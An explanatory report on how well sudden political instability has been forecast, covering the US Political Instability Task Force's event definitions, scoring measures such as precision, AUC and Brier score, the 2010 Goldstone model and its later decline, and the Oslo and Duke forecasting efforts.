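# How well sudden political instability has been forecast, and what the record suggests for shocks caused by AI

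## What counts as sudden instability, and how a forecast of it is scored

Forecasters of political instability try to estimate, months or years ahead, the chance that a country will suffer a civil war, a coup, a revolution, a mass killing or the collapse of its government. Governments and researchers have done this systematically since the 1990s. The best-known effort is the Political Instability Task Force, an academic research project funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. It began as the State Failure Task Force, and in 1994 researchers at the University of Maryland drew up its first list of past breakdowns.

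How good forecasts of sudden political instability have been depends heavily on which events are counted and how the forecasts are scored. The same model can be excellent by one measure and nearly useless by another.

### The events

*State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019) gives the rules for recognizing the four kinds of event the task force counts. Two are civil wars. In a revolutionary war, a politically organized group fights to overthrow the government, replace its leaders or seize power in one region. In an ethnic war, the challengers are a national, ethnic, religious or other communal minority seeking a major change in their status. Either kind counts only if each side mobilizes at least 1,000 people and the conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths over its whole course, with more than 100 in at least one year. Deaths from rioting and government repression count as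 well as deaths in battle.

An adverse regime change is an abrupt turn for the worse in how a country is governed. The main test is a fall of six points or more within three years on the Polity index, which rates every state from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Coders consider the index reliable only to within two points, so they review borderline cases individually, and these make up about 15% of the cases they examine. About a third of adverse regime changes involve the collapse of central authority. A revolution may overthrow the old order, a state may break up against its rulers' will, or a government may lose the ability to run at least half of its territory and population.

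The remaining category is mass killing. The task force calls it genocide when the victims are a communal group and politicide when they are political opponents. The killing must last at least six months, but there is no minimum number of deaths, because a few hundred deaths can destroy a small group.

These rules leave out some very sudden events. A peaceful move to democracy does not count as an adverse regime change, and a mass movement that topples a government without substantial violence does not count as a revolutionary war. Of the revolutions that ended communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989, only Romania's, which was bloody, is on the list in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010). The list also includes the Soviet break-up of 1991, but not the negotiated division of Czechoslovakia in 1993.

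Breakdowns in the same country are generally merged into one episode if they overlap or are separated by less than five years. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* treats Afghanistan from April 1978 as a single episode that began with a left-wing coup and continued through purges, a Soviet invasion, an insurgency and mass killing. Forecasters try to predict the start of an episode, called the instability onset. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003. Seventy-one were compound episodes like Afghanistan's, 44 were adverse regime changes alone, 25 were civil wars alone, and one, in Syria in 1981, was an isolated politicide.

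Coups have no category of their own here. A coup against an elected government will usually appear as an adverse regime change, but when one general replaces another, the Polity score may hardly change. Researchers who study the fall of leaders therefore use a different target. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) tried to forecast any entry or exit of a leader that breaks the country's own rules. They found 45 between March 2001 and March 2014. Classic military coups made up 35% and departures under mass protest 38%, while armed revolts and coups by civilians made up most of the rest. The 45 include the president of Mali, whom soldiers drove into hiding in 2012, and the Romanian prime minister Emil Boc, who resigned that year amid protests over austerity. Few people would call Romania in 2012 a failed state, so skill at forecasting irregular leadership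 changes is weak evidence of skill at forecasting state failure, and vice versa.

All these definitions classify events by what happens to the state, whatever the cause. An AI shock is a possible cause of such events. It is a rapid change, brought about by artificial intelligence (AI), that could destabilize a state. The main candidates are mass job loss, a financial crash, a large cyberattack, and AI that helps a small group seize power. Under these definitions, an instability onset would occur only if a war, an adverse regime change or a mass killing followed the shock.

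### How rare they are

The 141 episodes occurred in about 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The base rate was therefore 1.9%, or two to three onsets a year worldwide. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) later used task force data and counted 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017, or 2.0%.

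The average combines regions and periods that differed considerably. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 of the 141 episodes. Onsets also became less common, from 35 in the decade after 1964 to 17 in the nine years from 1995. The rate also depends on the unit of time. Beger and colleagues used months, and an irregular leadership change occurred in only 0.17% of their country-months.

Recent history matters most. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses a much lower bar than the task force, counting as an outbreak any month with a conflict death after a month without one. Just after fighting stops, the chance that it resumes in a given month is close to 40%. After two years of peace the monthly risk is about 0.5%, and after ten it is about 0.2%. Almost 90% of the outbreaks counted came within two years of the previous one. A model could score well on such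 data by repeatedly naming the countries that have just stopped fighting, which any foreign ministry desk officer could do from memory. The outbreaks worth forecasting are mostly hard onsets, which occur in countries with no recent conflict and are the rarest.

### Which country, when, and in what form

"Predicting instability" can mean saying which countries are at risk, when a breakdown will come, or what form it will take. Success at one does not carry over to the others.

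Identifying the countries at risk is the easiest part of forecasting instability. Beger and colleagues remark that no sensible person expects a military coup in Sweden, while few would be surprised by one in Egypt. Wealth, regime type and infant mortality distinguish such countries well, but they change slowly, so they are little help in predicting when instability will occur. Predictive Heuristics' *The right kind of variance* (2014), a post on a forecasting blog, compares how much each variable differs between countries with how much it changes within a country over time. Counts of protests, clashes and threats in news reports mostly change within countries, which makes them better candidates for predicting timing. Beger and colleagues' model treats the two problems separately, with one equation estimating whether a country is at risk at all and another estimating the time until its next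 irregular change.

The timing of violence is hard to predict even with very good data. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* describes an attempt to forecast local violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, using two decades of detailed records and hundreds of risk factors. The models reliably identified persistent hot spots but predicted new outbreaks poorly.

Many forecasters do not try to predict what form instability will take. Baillie and colleagues built a separate model for each kind of instability, but found that these performed badly because there were too few events of each kind to train them on, so they pooled all the kinds into one model. A warning from a pooled model doesn't specify whether to expect a coup or an ethnic war, and a government or an aid agency would be unlikely to prepare for both in the same way.

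### Alarms, hits and false alarms

Most models produce a probability for each country and period. To turn these probabilities into warnings, someone has to pick a cut-off and treat every case above it as a warning. Recall is the share of onsets that had a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were followed by an onset.

At the task force's base rate, 19 of every 1,000 country-years contain an onset. Goldstone and colleagues reported that their model correctly classified about 80% of onsets and 82% of stable years.

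| | Onset followed | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 177 | 192 |
| No alarm | 4 | 804 | 808 |
| Total | 19 | 981 | 1,000 |

The model misses only four onsets. Yet of its 192 alarms just 15 are right, a precision of about 8%. The reason is simple arithmetic: 18% of a very large number of stable years is far more than 80% of a very small number of onsets. As *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026), a paper on scoring forecasts, notes, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates. With *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the share of stable cases that draw a false alarm,

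precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

If *R* stays at 80% and *F* at 18%, the share of alarms that are right falls as the base rate, *b*, falls. Goldstone and colleagues developed their model on a sample with three stable country-years for every onset, a base rate of 25%. About 60% of alarms would be right in that sample, compared with 8% at the real rate of 1.9%. At 0.2%, the monthly rate for hard onsets in Mueller and Rauh's data, fewer than 1% of alarms would be right.

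This is why "80% accurate" misleads. Most readers will take it to mean that four warnings in five come true, but the true share is about a tenth of that. The share of all country-years classified correctly is also misleading. The model in the table gets 82% right, while a rule of never raising an alarm gets 98% right even though it misses every case of instability. Beger and colleagues call this the accuracy paradox; on their monthly data, the same rule scores 99.8%.

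The model is still useful. An onset follows about 8% of its alarms and about 0.5% of the cases it does not flag, a sixteenfold difference in risk, and it gives an analyst 192 country-years to watch instead of 1,000. A real model had similar results. When Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on 1995 to 2004, the fifth of country-years it ranked as riskiest contained 18 of the 21 onsets, along with 233 country-years that stayed stable, for a recall of 86% and a precision of 7%.

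Whether such a shortlist is good enough depends on its use. Mueller and Rauh treat the cut-off as a matter of cost. A government should accept many false alarms if war is very expensive and prevention is cheap, but act only on the few highest risks if prevention is expensive or seldom works. With a low cut-off, the model of Beger and colleagues picked out 22 of 44 irregular leadership changes and raised 2,199 false alarms. With a higher one, it picked out 4 and raised 77 false alarms. Strict monthly scoring counts an alarm as false even if it names the right country in the wrong month, and 38 of those 77 fell within six months of a real change. Counting these 38 as correct raises precision from 5% to 52%.

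### Scores that need no cut-off

Because any cut-off is partly arbitrary, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of stable cases wrongly flagged as the cut-off loosens. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen onset case above a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

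The AUC ignores the base rate, which makes models of rare events look better than they are. On the last two years of their data, Beger and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.84, but at the cut-off they chose it caught only a quarter of the leadership changes, and only 7% of its alarms were right. For this reason Baillie and colleagues prefer the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) also gives priority to that measure and reports the AUC beside it, following the practice of ViEWS, an early-warning system for armed conflict. Guessing would score roughly the base rate on this measure, about 0.02 for instability onsets, so a score of 0.10 looks low next to an AUC but is five times what guessing would achieve.

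Neither area reveals whether the probabilities themselves are right. A model could put every country in the correct order and still give each a risk ten times too high. The Brier score does address this. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better:

- Forecast of 10%, no onset follows: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.
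- Forecast of 10%, an onset follows: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81.

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, as *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) points out, but that is not a useful benchmark for political instability. Someone who answered 1.9% for every country in every year would score just under 0.02 without knowing anything about any of them, and a model's Brier score is meaningful only when compared with that figure. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict, warns that a model trained to keep its average error low is unlikely to predict an onset, because the reward for a correct call is too small relative to the risk of a wrong one.

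Scores from different forecasters are seldom directly comparable, because changing the event, the period or the set of countries is enough to change every number above. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found considerable variation in the systems' key parameters.

### Testing on data the model has not seen

These scores are weak evidence of a model's forecasting ability if researchers calculate them on the same data they used to build the model. With a hundred or so onsets and dozens of candidate variables, researchers can easily find a formula that fits chance patterns in past data but fails on new data, which statisticians call overfitting. An out-of-sample test guards against this by fitting the model on one set of data and scoring it on another. Of eight earlier models that Baillie and colleagues reviewed, three had no such test,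 including two of the most influential models of civil war.

A fair test also fits the model only on data from before the period it forecasts. Goldstone and colleagues fitted their model on data up to 1994, ranked the world's countries for 1995, then added a year of data and ranked them again for 1996, and so on to 2004. Mueller and Rauh did the same month by month. Even this is easier than real forecasting, because researchers already know a good deal about how those years turned out when they choose variables and definitions.

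## Tests on past data: the US task force's model and its decline

The task force began in 1994, when Vice President Al Gore asked for a study of why states fail. The CIA hired a group of academics as consultants, and they collected data on anything that might distinguish countries that fail from those that don't. Their worldwide data set eventually held 1,231 variables, many of them recoded versions of others. The early global model used only three factors: partial democracy, high infant mortality and little foreign trade.

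### An error in the early probabilities

The first scholarly check independent of the task force and the CIA was King and Zeng's *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001). The two political scientists judged the task force's data the best in existence on the subject, but found that its published probabilities of failure were much too high.

The mistake came from a legitimate shortcut. Failures are so rare that most of the work of gathering data would go into stable countries. The task force therefore took every failure and only a random sample of the rest, as epidemiologists do when they study a rare disease. A model fitted to such a sample produces probabilities for a world in which failure is as common as it is in the sample. To convert them to the real world, one has to shrink the odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. With *b* for the base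 rate and *s* for the share of failures in the sample,

real odds = sample odds × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*].

If a quarter of the sample are failures and the base rate is 1.6%, correcting for the difference divides the odds of failure by about twenty. The task force left out this correction. King (2005), in the blog post *State Failure*, gives two examples. The task force put Brazil's chance of failing at 72%, but its model implied 11% after the correction. For Somalia, the correction lowered the estimate from 45% to 4%.

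The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, so their order stays the same. The error therefore made no difference to officials who used the forecasts only to decide which countries to watch first, but it badly misled anyone who took 72% to be Brazil's actual chance of collapse.

The correction also changes what the task force's alarms meant. The early model raised an alarm when the uncorrected probability passed about 25%, which King and Zeng converted to a real probability of 1.6%. Raising an alarm at probability *p* makes sense if missing a failure is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 3 at 25% and about 60 at 1.6%. King and Zeng suspected the task force may have meant to use 3. They added that 60 might even be too low for people living in the countries at risk, and suggested asking policymakers what ratio they would choose.

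King and Zeng then built a better model. It averaged the results of 13 neural networks, which can pick up combinations of conditions that a simple formula would miss. They ranked correcting the probabilities as the largest source of the improvement and the neural networks as the second largest.

The government required the task force to leave the United States out of all its analyses, a gap no statistical method could close. King raised this in September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, when a third of the New Orleans police had failed to report for work. King argued that authority there had at least partly collapsed by the task force's own definitions, and that probably neither its model nor the neural networks could have forecast it.

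The task force changed its name soon after the critique. According to a timeline from Parus Analytics, a political forecasting consultancy, the State Failure project ended in 2001 and the Political Instability Task Force started in 2002.

### How the 2010 model works

The renamed group's best-known product is the model that Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010. They kept the epidemiologists' design but applied it more carefully. They could use 117 of the 141 episodes on their list. For the other 24, they lacked reliable data from two years before the onset because the country was too new or the episode began too early.

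They then matched each onset with three stable cases from the same region and year. For example, if instability began in a sub-Saharan African country in 1969, they picked three countries at random from those in the region that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, and used data from 1967 for all four. This gave 351 stable cases to compare with the 117 onsets. They repeated the random draw twice to check whether the choice of stable countries affected the results, which hardly changed.

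To estimate how much each risk factor matters, they used conditional logistic regression, which compares countries only within their matched group. Each country gets a score, *s*, the weighted sum of its risk factors. In a group of one onset and three stable cases, the probability that country 1 is the one that breaks down is

exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)].

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the actual breakdowns as probable as possible. Anything that all four countries share, such as a continental drought or the end of the Cold War, cancels out of the formula.

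Four variables remained in the model, and three of them are simple. Infant mortality is measured against the world average for the year, so that a country isn't rated safer just because medicine has improved everywhere. A country is in a "bad neighbourhood" if at least four bordering states have major civil or ethnic conflict. State-led discrimination means severe political or economic discrimination against at least one minority.

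The fourth variable, regime type, accounts for most of the model's predictive power. Goldstone and colleagues replaced the overall Polity score, on which very different regimes can get the same middling score, with two of its components: how a country chooses its chief executive and how openly people can compete in politics. Full autocracies, such as North Korea and Saudi Arabia, have neither real contests for the top office nor free participation. Full democracies have both. Partial autocracies, such as Jordan and Singapore, have some of one without the other. Singapore, for example, holds competitive elections but tightly controls participation. Partial democracies choose their leaders in competitive elections and do not effectively repress opposition, but the elections are not fully fair or participation is not fully open.

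The model further divides partial democracies by whether they have factionalism. In Polity, factionalism means a winner-take-all struggle between polarized blocs that pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise, often with mass confrontations in the streets. Goldstone and colleagues give the examples of Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup.

The table shows their odds ratios. For each regime type, the figure is the odds of an onset two years later divided by the odds for an otherwise identical full autocracy.

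| Risk factor | All onsets (95% interval) | Civil wars | Adverse regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5 to 16) | 7.0 | 17 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 (13.5 to 101) | 28.5 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2 to 18) | 2.7 | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (0.7 to 10) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Infant mortality, 75th against 25th percentile | 6.6 (2.9 to 15) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
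| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 22.0 (3.4 to 142) | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.5) | 3.2 | 0.6 |

An odds ratio of 37 means that the odds of instability are 37 times as high, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. If a full autocracy had a 0.5% chance of an onset of instability, a partial democracy with factionalism but otherwise the same would have a chance of about 16%, which is 31 times as high. In a matched group of one such democracy and three full autocracies, all otherwise alike, the formula gives a 92% probability that if one of the four breaks down, it will be the democracy.

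The intervals are wide because the cases are few. Only 11 onsets, for example, occurred in countries with conflict in four or more neighbours. The figure of 157 for adverse regime changes calls for particular caution because it partly reflects how such changes are defined. They are usually marked by a six-point fall on the Polity scale, and a full autocracy is already too near the bottom to fall that far, though it can still qualify through revolution or collapse. Full democracies are a fairer comparison because they have the most room to fall. Dividing 157 by 3.5 gives odds about 45 times those of full democracies, so most of the effect of factionalism cannot be an artefact of the scale.

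In the results shown here, discrimination and bad neighbourhoods raised the risk of civil war but had no clear effect on adverse regime changes. The effect of bad neighbourhoods on regime changes was statistically significant with the other two random draws of stable cases, and was the only finding that depended on the draw.

### What the model left out

Goldstone and colleagues also tested economic growth, inflation, income per head, income inequality, corruption, ethnic diversity, the share of young people in the population, oil exports and damage from drought. None was statistically significant once the model included its four variables. Openness to trade, one of the three main variables in the early model, was not significant either.

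The task force had expected to need a complicated model, with rates of change, interactions between variables and a separate version for each kind of instability, but nothing it tried beat the simple one. Neural networks, which had given King and Zeng a real gain, brought no substantial improvement. Since the two teams used different variables and lists of cases, this does not settle whether flexible models are better. It does suggest that a few slow-moving national statistics contain much of the information available in the full set.

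Goldstone and colleagues also compared their variables with those in a well-known civil war model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, which include income, population, mountainous terrain and oil. On the same cases, the task force's variables correctly classified 82% of onsets, against 71% for Fearon and Laitin's. The advantage was similar for civil wars alone, the events Fearon and Laitin had built their model to explain.

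Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011), in *Racing Horses*, objected that such a comparison means little without margins of error, and asked whether the two models' confidence intervals might overlap. With 115 onsets, a standard calculation gives intervals of about 75% to 89% for the task force's variables and 63% to 80% for the rival's, so they overlap somewhat. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, because both were tested on the same cases and probably made many of the same errors. The task force's model also had an advantage because the task force had chosen its variables using the same data. Its lead is probably real but smaller than 11 points.

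Changing the lead time made little difference to the model's accuracy. The model was only slightly more accurate with data from one year before the onset than with data from two years before, and it was still about 75% accurate with data from four years before. This helps anyone who wants a long warning, but it also means that the model picks up lasting vulnerability and little of what changes in the last year or two before a breakdown.

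After a country first entered the riskiest tenth, its estimated chance of an onset of instability was almost one half within five years and nearly 70% within ten. These estimates also show that a country was at high risk but give only a vague idea of when to act.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

The matched samples made the task easier than real forecasting, partly because they excluded countries that had just come out of instability or were about to enter it. The year-by-year test on 1995 to 2004 was harder. It simulated an analyst who started in 1994 and used the model to rank every eligible country by its risk of instability two years ahead. For this test, Goldstone and colleagues corrected the probabilities with King and Zeng's methods.

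The model had placed 18 of the 21 onsets in its riskiest fifth, including 14 in the riskiest tenth. No onset occurred in the safest two-fifths. The breakdowns on the list include those in Albania in 1996, Haiti in 1999 and the Central African Republic in 2003.

The 233 false alarms come to 13 for every onset caught. In a typical year the analyst would have listed about 25 countries, of which roughly two would have broken down in the year forecast. A list of only the riskiest tenth of countries would have had about 12 names a year, and about 11% of them would have broken down in the year forecast, but it would have missed seven onsets in the decade instead of three. Some of the countries behind the false alarms probably broke down later, since many high-risk countries do so within five years. An agency that can monitor 25 countries could use the longer list, but one choosing where to send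 peacekeepers next spring would need something else to narrow it down.

This was only partly a test on unseen data. The analyst's weights came from earlier years alone, which is the usual standard, but the model also relied on choices that no one in 1994 could have known to make. Goldstone and colleagues had picked its four variables using data up to 2003, and had drawn the boundaries between regime types with the same data. They set the threshold for a bad neighbourhood at four countries in conflict because, of the thresholds and formulas they tried, that one gave the most accurate model.

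They pointed out that only 200 of the 1,246 country-years in the test had been in the samples used to build the model. But stable years are plentiful, so the overlap in onsets matters more, and 17 of the 21 onsets had been on the original list of cases. The other four, in Guinea in 2000 and in Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004, were added only in a later update, so they come closest to testing the whole procedure on cases not used to develop it. The model put three of the four in the top fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to distinguish an excellent model from a mediocre one.

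The danger of choosing variables this way grows with the number of candidates. If none of the early data set's 1,231 variables were related to state failure, about 60 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Goldstone and colleagues guarded against this by preferring accuracy to significance, keeping the model small and checking it on three sets of stable cases. But they compared all three sets with the same 117 onsets, so a variable that fitted those onsets by chance would have passed every check.

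The model did more than pick out African countries, although the ranking in this test also took region into account. When Goldstone and colleagues fitted the model to sub-Saharan Africa alone, it distinguished onsets of instability from stable cases with an average accuracy of 85%, slightly better than in the world as a whole.

### Whether factionalism already contains the violence

The model depends heavily on the category of factional partial democracies, so it matters what Polity's coders count as factional. Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, examined the coding rules behind an older finding that regimes in the middle of the Polity scale are the most prone to civil war. The rules describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mention civil war as an extreme form of it, so a country might get a middling score because it was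 already violent. When Vreeland removed the components that contain this category, the link between middling regimes and civil war disappeared.

If the objection also applies to the task force's model, the model's main finding is that political violence tends to be followed by more political violence. That was already well known, and it doesn't support the idea that a certain kind of political system causes wars.

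Goldstone and colleagues tested this by adding direct measures of violence and protest, taken from a standard cross-national data collection, to their four variables. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should have shrunk once the model included these measures. But neither the odds ratios for regime type nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. They concluded that the danger lies in how political elites relate to each other, when politics under half-democratic institutions is polarized between exclusive identities or ideologies.

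The reply deals with the simplest version of the objection but is less convincing against two others. First, counts of riots and demonstrations are crude, and a coder who reads a country's political history closely may well notice a brewing conflict that the counts miss. Second, for most of the period, coders were judging years long past, and someone who decides whether a country was factional in 1967 may know that it went to war in 1969. Adding more variables to the regression cannot remove the effect of hindsight, so the codes would have to be fixed before the outcome is known.

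The definition of a factional country has also broadened in a way that would worry Vreeland. In a later analysis, the Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains the Polity data, includes years of "interregnum", Polity's term for a collapse of central authority. A forecast of collapse would be of little use if it relied on a collapse already under way.

An explanation of war is seriously weakened if its supposed cause includes the war's early stages. Low-level violence two years before a war is still a good warning sign for forecasters, provided that someone records it at the time. The objection therefore does more damage to Goldstone and colleagues' claim that institutions matter most than to their list of countries at risk.

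### The decline after 2004

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model using new data from another decade of events. From 2005 to 2014, the model correctly predicted 6 of 17 onsets of instability (35.3%), compared with 86% in the decade before.

A random fifth of the world's countries would be expected to include three or four of 17 onsets, and would include six or more about one time in ten. The model's record over this decade is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. Because there were so few onsets, the 95% confidence interval for the share the model would catch is wide, from 14% to 62%. For the earlier decade it is 64% to 97%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a drop this large would occur only about once in 500 times if the model had been equally good in both decades. That calculation is slightly biased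 against the model because it starts from the model's best period, but a more generous one would still leave a marked decline.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 do not by themselves account for the decline. The uprisings were a plausible explanation because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as the safest kind of regime when other risk factors are equal. But the model missed 11 onsets, and ten of them would have to be excluded to bring its recall back to 86%.

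They also found that the model's performance had varied considerably over time, and that it peaked in exactly the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. Overfitting must explain part of the later decline, because the model's makers knew the events of 1995 to 2003 when they chose the variables and did not know those from 2005 on. But overfitting alone would not explain why the model did worse in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, since its makers knew the events of those decades equally well.

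Bowlsby and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the causes of instability change over time. Half-democratic regimes divided by factions may have been especially fragile in the 1990s, when many countries had just begun to hold competitive elections and the superpowers had stopped supporting their client states. Twenty years later, the main sources of fragility may have been different. This explanation fits the variation before 1995 better than overfitting does. It also better fits their finding of similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder and one of armed conflict by Håvard Hegre and colleagues. Chenoweth is one of Bowlsby's co-authors, so the critique covers her own work, and Ulfelder helped to build the task force's model.

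Still, saying that "the causes change" describes the model's failure more than it explains it. The explanation would be much stronger if someone could say in advance which causes were about to become less important. In 2005, a user could not have learned from the model's output that its forecasts would be so much worse over the next ten years than over the previous ten, and the test results available at the time suggested the opposite.

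The decline also weakens Goldstone and colleagues' argument that the model's accuracy was a reason for scholars to turn from the economic to the institutional roots of instability. Bowlsby and colleagues warn against treating predictive success as proof of a theory, or predictive failure as disproof. A variable can forecast well for a decade because it happens to coincide with what is actually causing instability at the time.

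### After the model

The task force's public work has declined since. George Mason University hosted its data and analysis until 2012, the year Goldstone left, according to the university's page *Political Instability Task Force*. Researchers connected with the task force later moved on to forecasting the irregular fall of leaders. The public list of instability cases stops in 2018, and in early 2020 the task force ended its support for the Polity data, as the Center for Systemic Peace records in *The Polity Project*. It is unclear whether the task force still works for the CIA out of public view.

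The end of that support makes the 2010 model harder to run today. Its most important variable comes from Polity, whose published series ends in 2018. A current forecast would need new codes for every country, including a judgement on which partial democracies are factional, and the results would depend heavily on who made those judgements.

Newer models avoid some of these problems by selecting again each year from many variables. In *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility*, Margalef (2026) forecasts state failure one year ahead in 160 countries from 2005 to 2021, which includes the whole decade in which the task force's model performed poorly. The method is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data. Margalef refits it every year using only past data. The definition of failure is much broader than the task force's and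 covers armed conflict and loss of control over territory, as well as a combination of weak, corrupt institutions and declining public services.

The model has an AUC of 0.96 over all country-years, but 0.84 for countries that were not already in failure. The area under the precision-recall curve falls further, from 0.84 to 0.17. Much of the model's performance over all country-years comes from persistence, because about 75% of states that have failed are still in failure a year later. Armed conflict alone shows the same pattern, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.78 over all cases and 0.13 for onsets.

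An AUC of 0.84 for onsets is respectable, and it suggests that forecasting was still possible after 2004. It does not show that a random forest would have caught the 11 onsets the task force's model missed, because Margalef counts different events and forecasts one year ahead instead of two. Civil liberties, electoral democracy and the exclusion of social groups from power were among the variables that contributed most to the forecasts once Margalef set aside those that define failure. Growth and inflation contributed little, as in the task force's model.

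## Forecasts published in advance and later compared with events

All the results so far come from tests on past data. A forecast published before the event is stronger evidence, because its makers cannot use hindsight to choose variables or definitions. They also have to work with the data available at the time, which are often incomplete.

Political breakdowns are so rare that several years of published forecasts may yield only a handful of events to score. Forecasters can also still choose a flattering measure of accuracy afterwards, unless they specify one beforehand.

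### The Oslo forecasts of armed conflict

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo published the probability of civil conflict for every country in every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) sorted countries into three conditions: no conflict, minor conflict and major conflict (more than 1,000 deaths in a year). It used data from 1970 to 2009 to estimate how likely a country was to move from one condition to another, given its population, infant mortality, age structure, education, oil dependence, ethnic divisions and neighbours.

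The model forecasts decades ahead by simulating one year at a time. It draws each country's condition for the first year at random, according to that country's probabilities. The result is then used to calculate the next year's probabilities for the country and its neighbours. Demographic projections from the United Nations and others supply future values for variables such as population and education. The simulation is run many times, and the forecast for a country in 2018 is the share of runs in which it has a conflict that year.

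Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, compared the forecasts for 2010 to 2018 with events. Two of the three had worked on the original forecasts. The table compares their results with those of the earlier test on past data, in which the team fitted the model to data from 1970–2000 and scored it on 2007–2009.

| | Cut-off | Conflicts caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
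| Test on 2007–2009 | 30% | 79% | 8.5% |
| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 30% | nearly 70% | 3.5% |
| Published forecasts, 2010–2018 | 50% | 30% | 0.6% |

At the 30% cut-off, the published forecasts correctly predicted somewhat fewer conflicts than the test had suggested, but their false positive rate was less than half as high. They predicted conflict less often than expected and were not clearly less accurate. They did much better than the task force's model did over nearly the same years, even though the Oslo team forecast up to nine years ahead without updating anything.

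The Oslo team counted conflicts under way, whereas the task force counted onsets, so the two records are not directly comparable. About 15% of countries had an internal conflict in 2009. If that share held, and if the false positive rate is a share of peaceful cases, as in the 2013 paper, then about 78% of the forecasts above the 30% cut-off were right, as were about 90% of those above 50%. Much of that precision probably comes from existing conflicts continuing, as it did in Margalef's results. Nygård and colleagues give no separate hit rate for new wars, which would be a harder test.

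The model correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015, and it identified most of the minor conflicts that later grew into major ones, including those in Niger and the Central African Republic. It also predicted the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011. Nygård and colleagues attribute these misses to the lack of any variable for political upheaval, such as the Arab uprisings that preceded both wars. The model often identified the country that would have a war but not the year it would start.

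Adding a variable for upheaval would not easily have fixed this. The team could project infant mortality and education to 2050 because both change slowly and demographers already forecast them. Nobody publishes a projection of mass protests for 2030, so a long-range model cannot include the information that might have revealed the danger in Syria.

The team had also forecast that the share of countries with internal conflict would fall to 7% by 2050, with an especially large decline in Western Asia and North Africa. That forecast has decades to run, but it began badly because of the conflicts in Libya and Syria, which are both in that region. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021), a fuller evaluation, found that the model had missed some important regional shifts and was worse at predicting minor conflicts than major ones. ViEWS, a newer system that Hegre helped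 build, forecasts over a much shorter period, and Hegre (2020) found that its first eighteen months of published forecasts compared well with its results in earlier tests.

### Six-month forecasts of irregular leadership change

From 2014, the Duke University team made forecasts for the task force that were meant to help with timing. They covered six months and used monthly data, including counts of protests and clashes in news reports. Beger and colleagues built seven models, each based on one explanation of why leaders fall: the leader's own position, public discontent, the factors in the task force's 2010 model, protest, contagion from neighbouring countries, internal conflict and financial trouble.

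Each model's separate equations for risk and timing draw on different variables. In the financial model, for example, wealth, population and repression help to determine whether a country is at risk, while inflation and foreign reserves determine how soon its leader might fall. Let π be the probability that a country is at risk, *f*(*t*) the probability that an at-risk country has its next irregular change in month *t*, and *S*(*t*) the probability that it gets as far as month *t* without one. In the standard form of such a model, the forecast for a country that has been quiet until month *t* is

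π*f*(*t*) / [(1 − π) + π*S*(*t*)].

The denominator is the probability of a quiet spell this long, including in countries that were never in danger. A long quiet spell is therefore evidence that a country was never in danger.

The team then combined the seven forecasts into one, called an ensemble. It fitted the models on data up to 2009 and weighted them by how well they predicted events from January 2010 to April 2012, with extra credit for predictions that the other models did not make. The contagion model received 68% of the weight, the internal conflict model 29%, and the other five, including the one based on the task force's work, less than 1% each. The weighting period included the Arab uprisings, when revolts spread from country to country, and this probably gave the contagion model more weight than it would have received in a calmer period.

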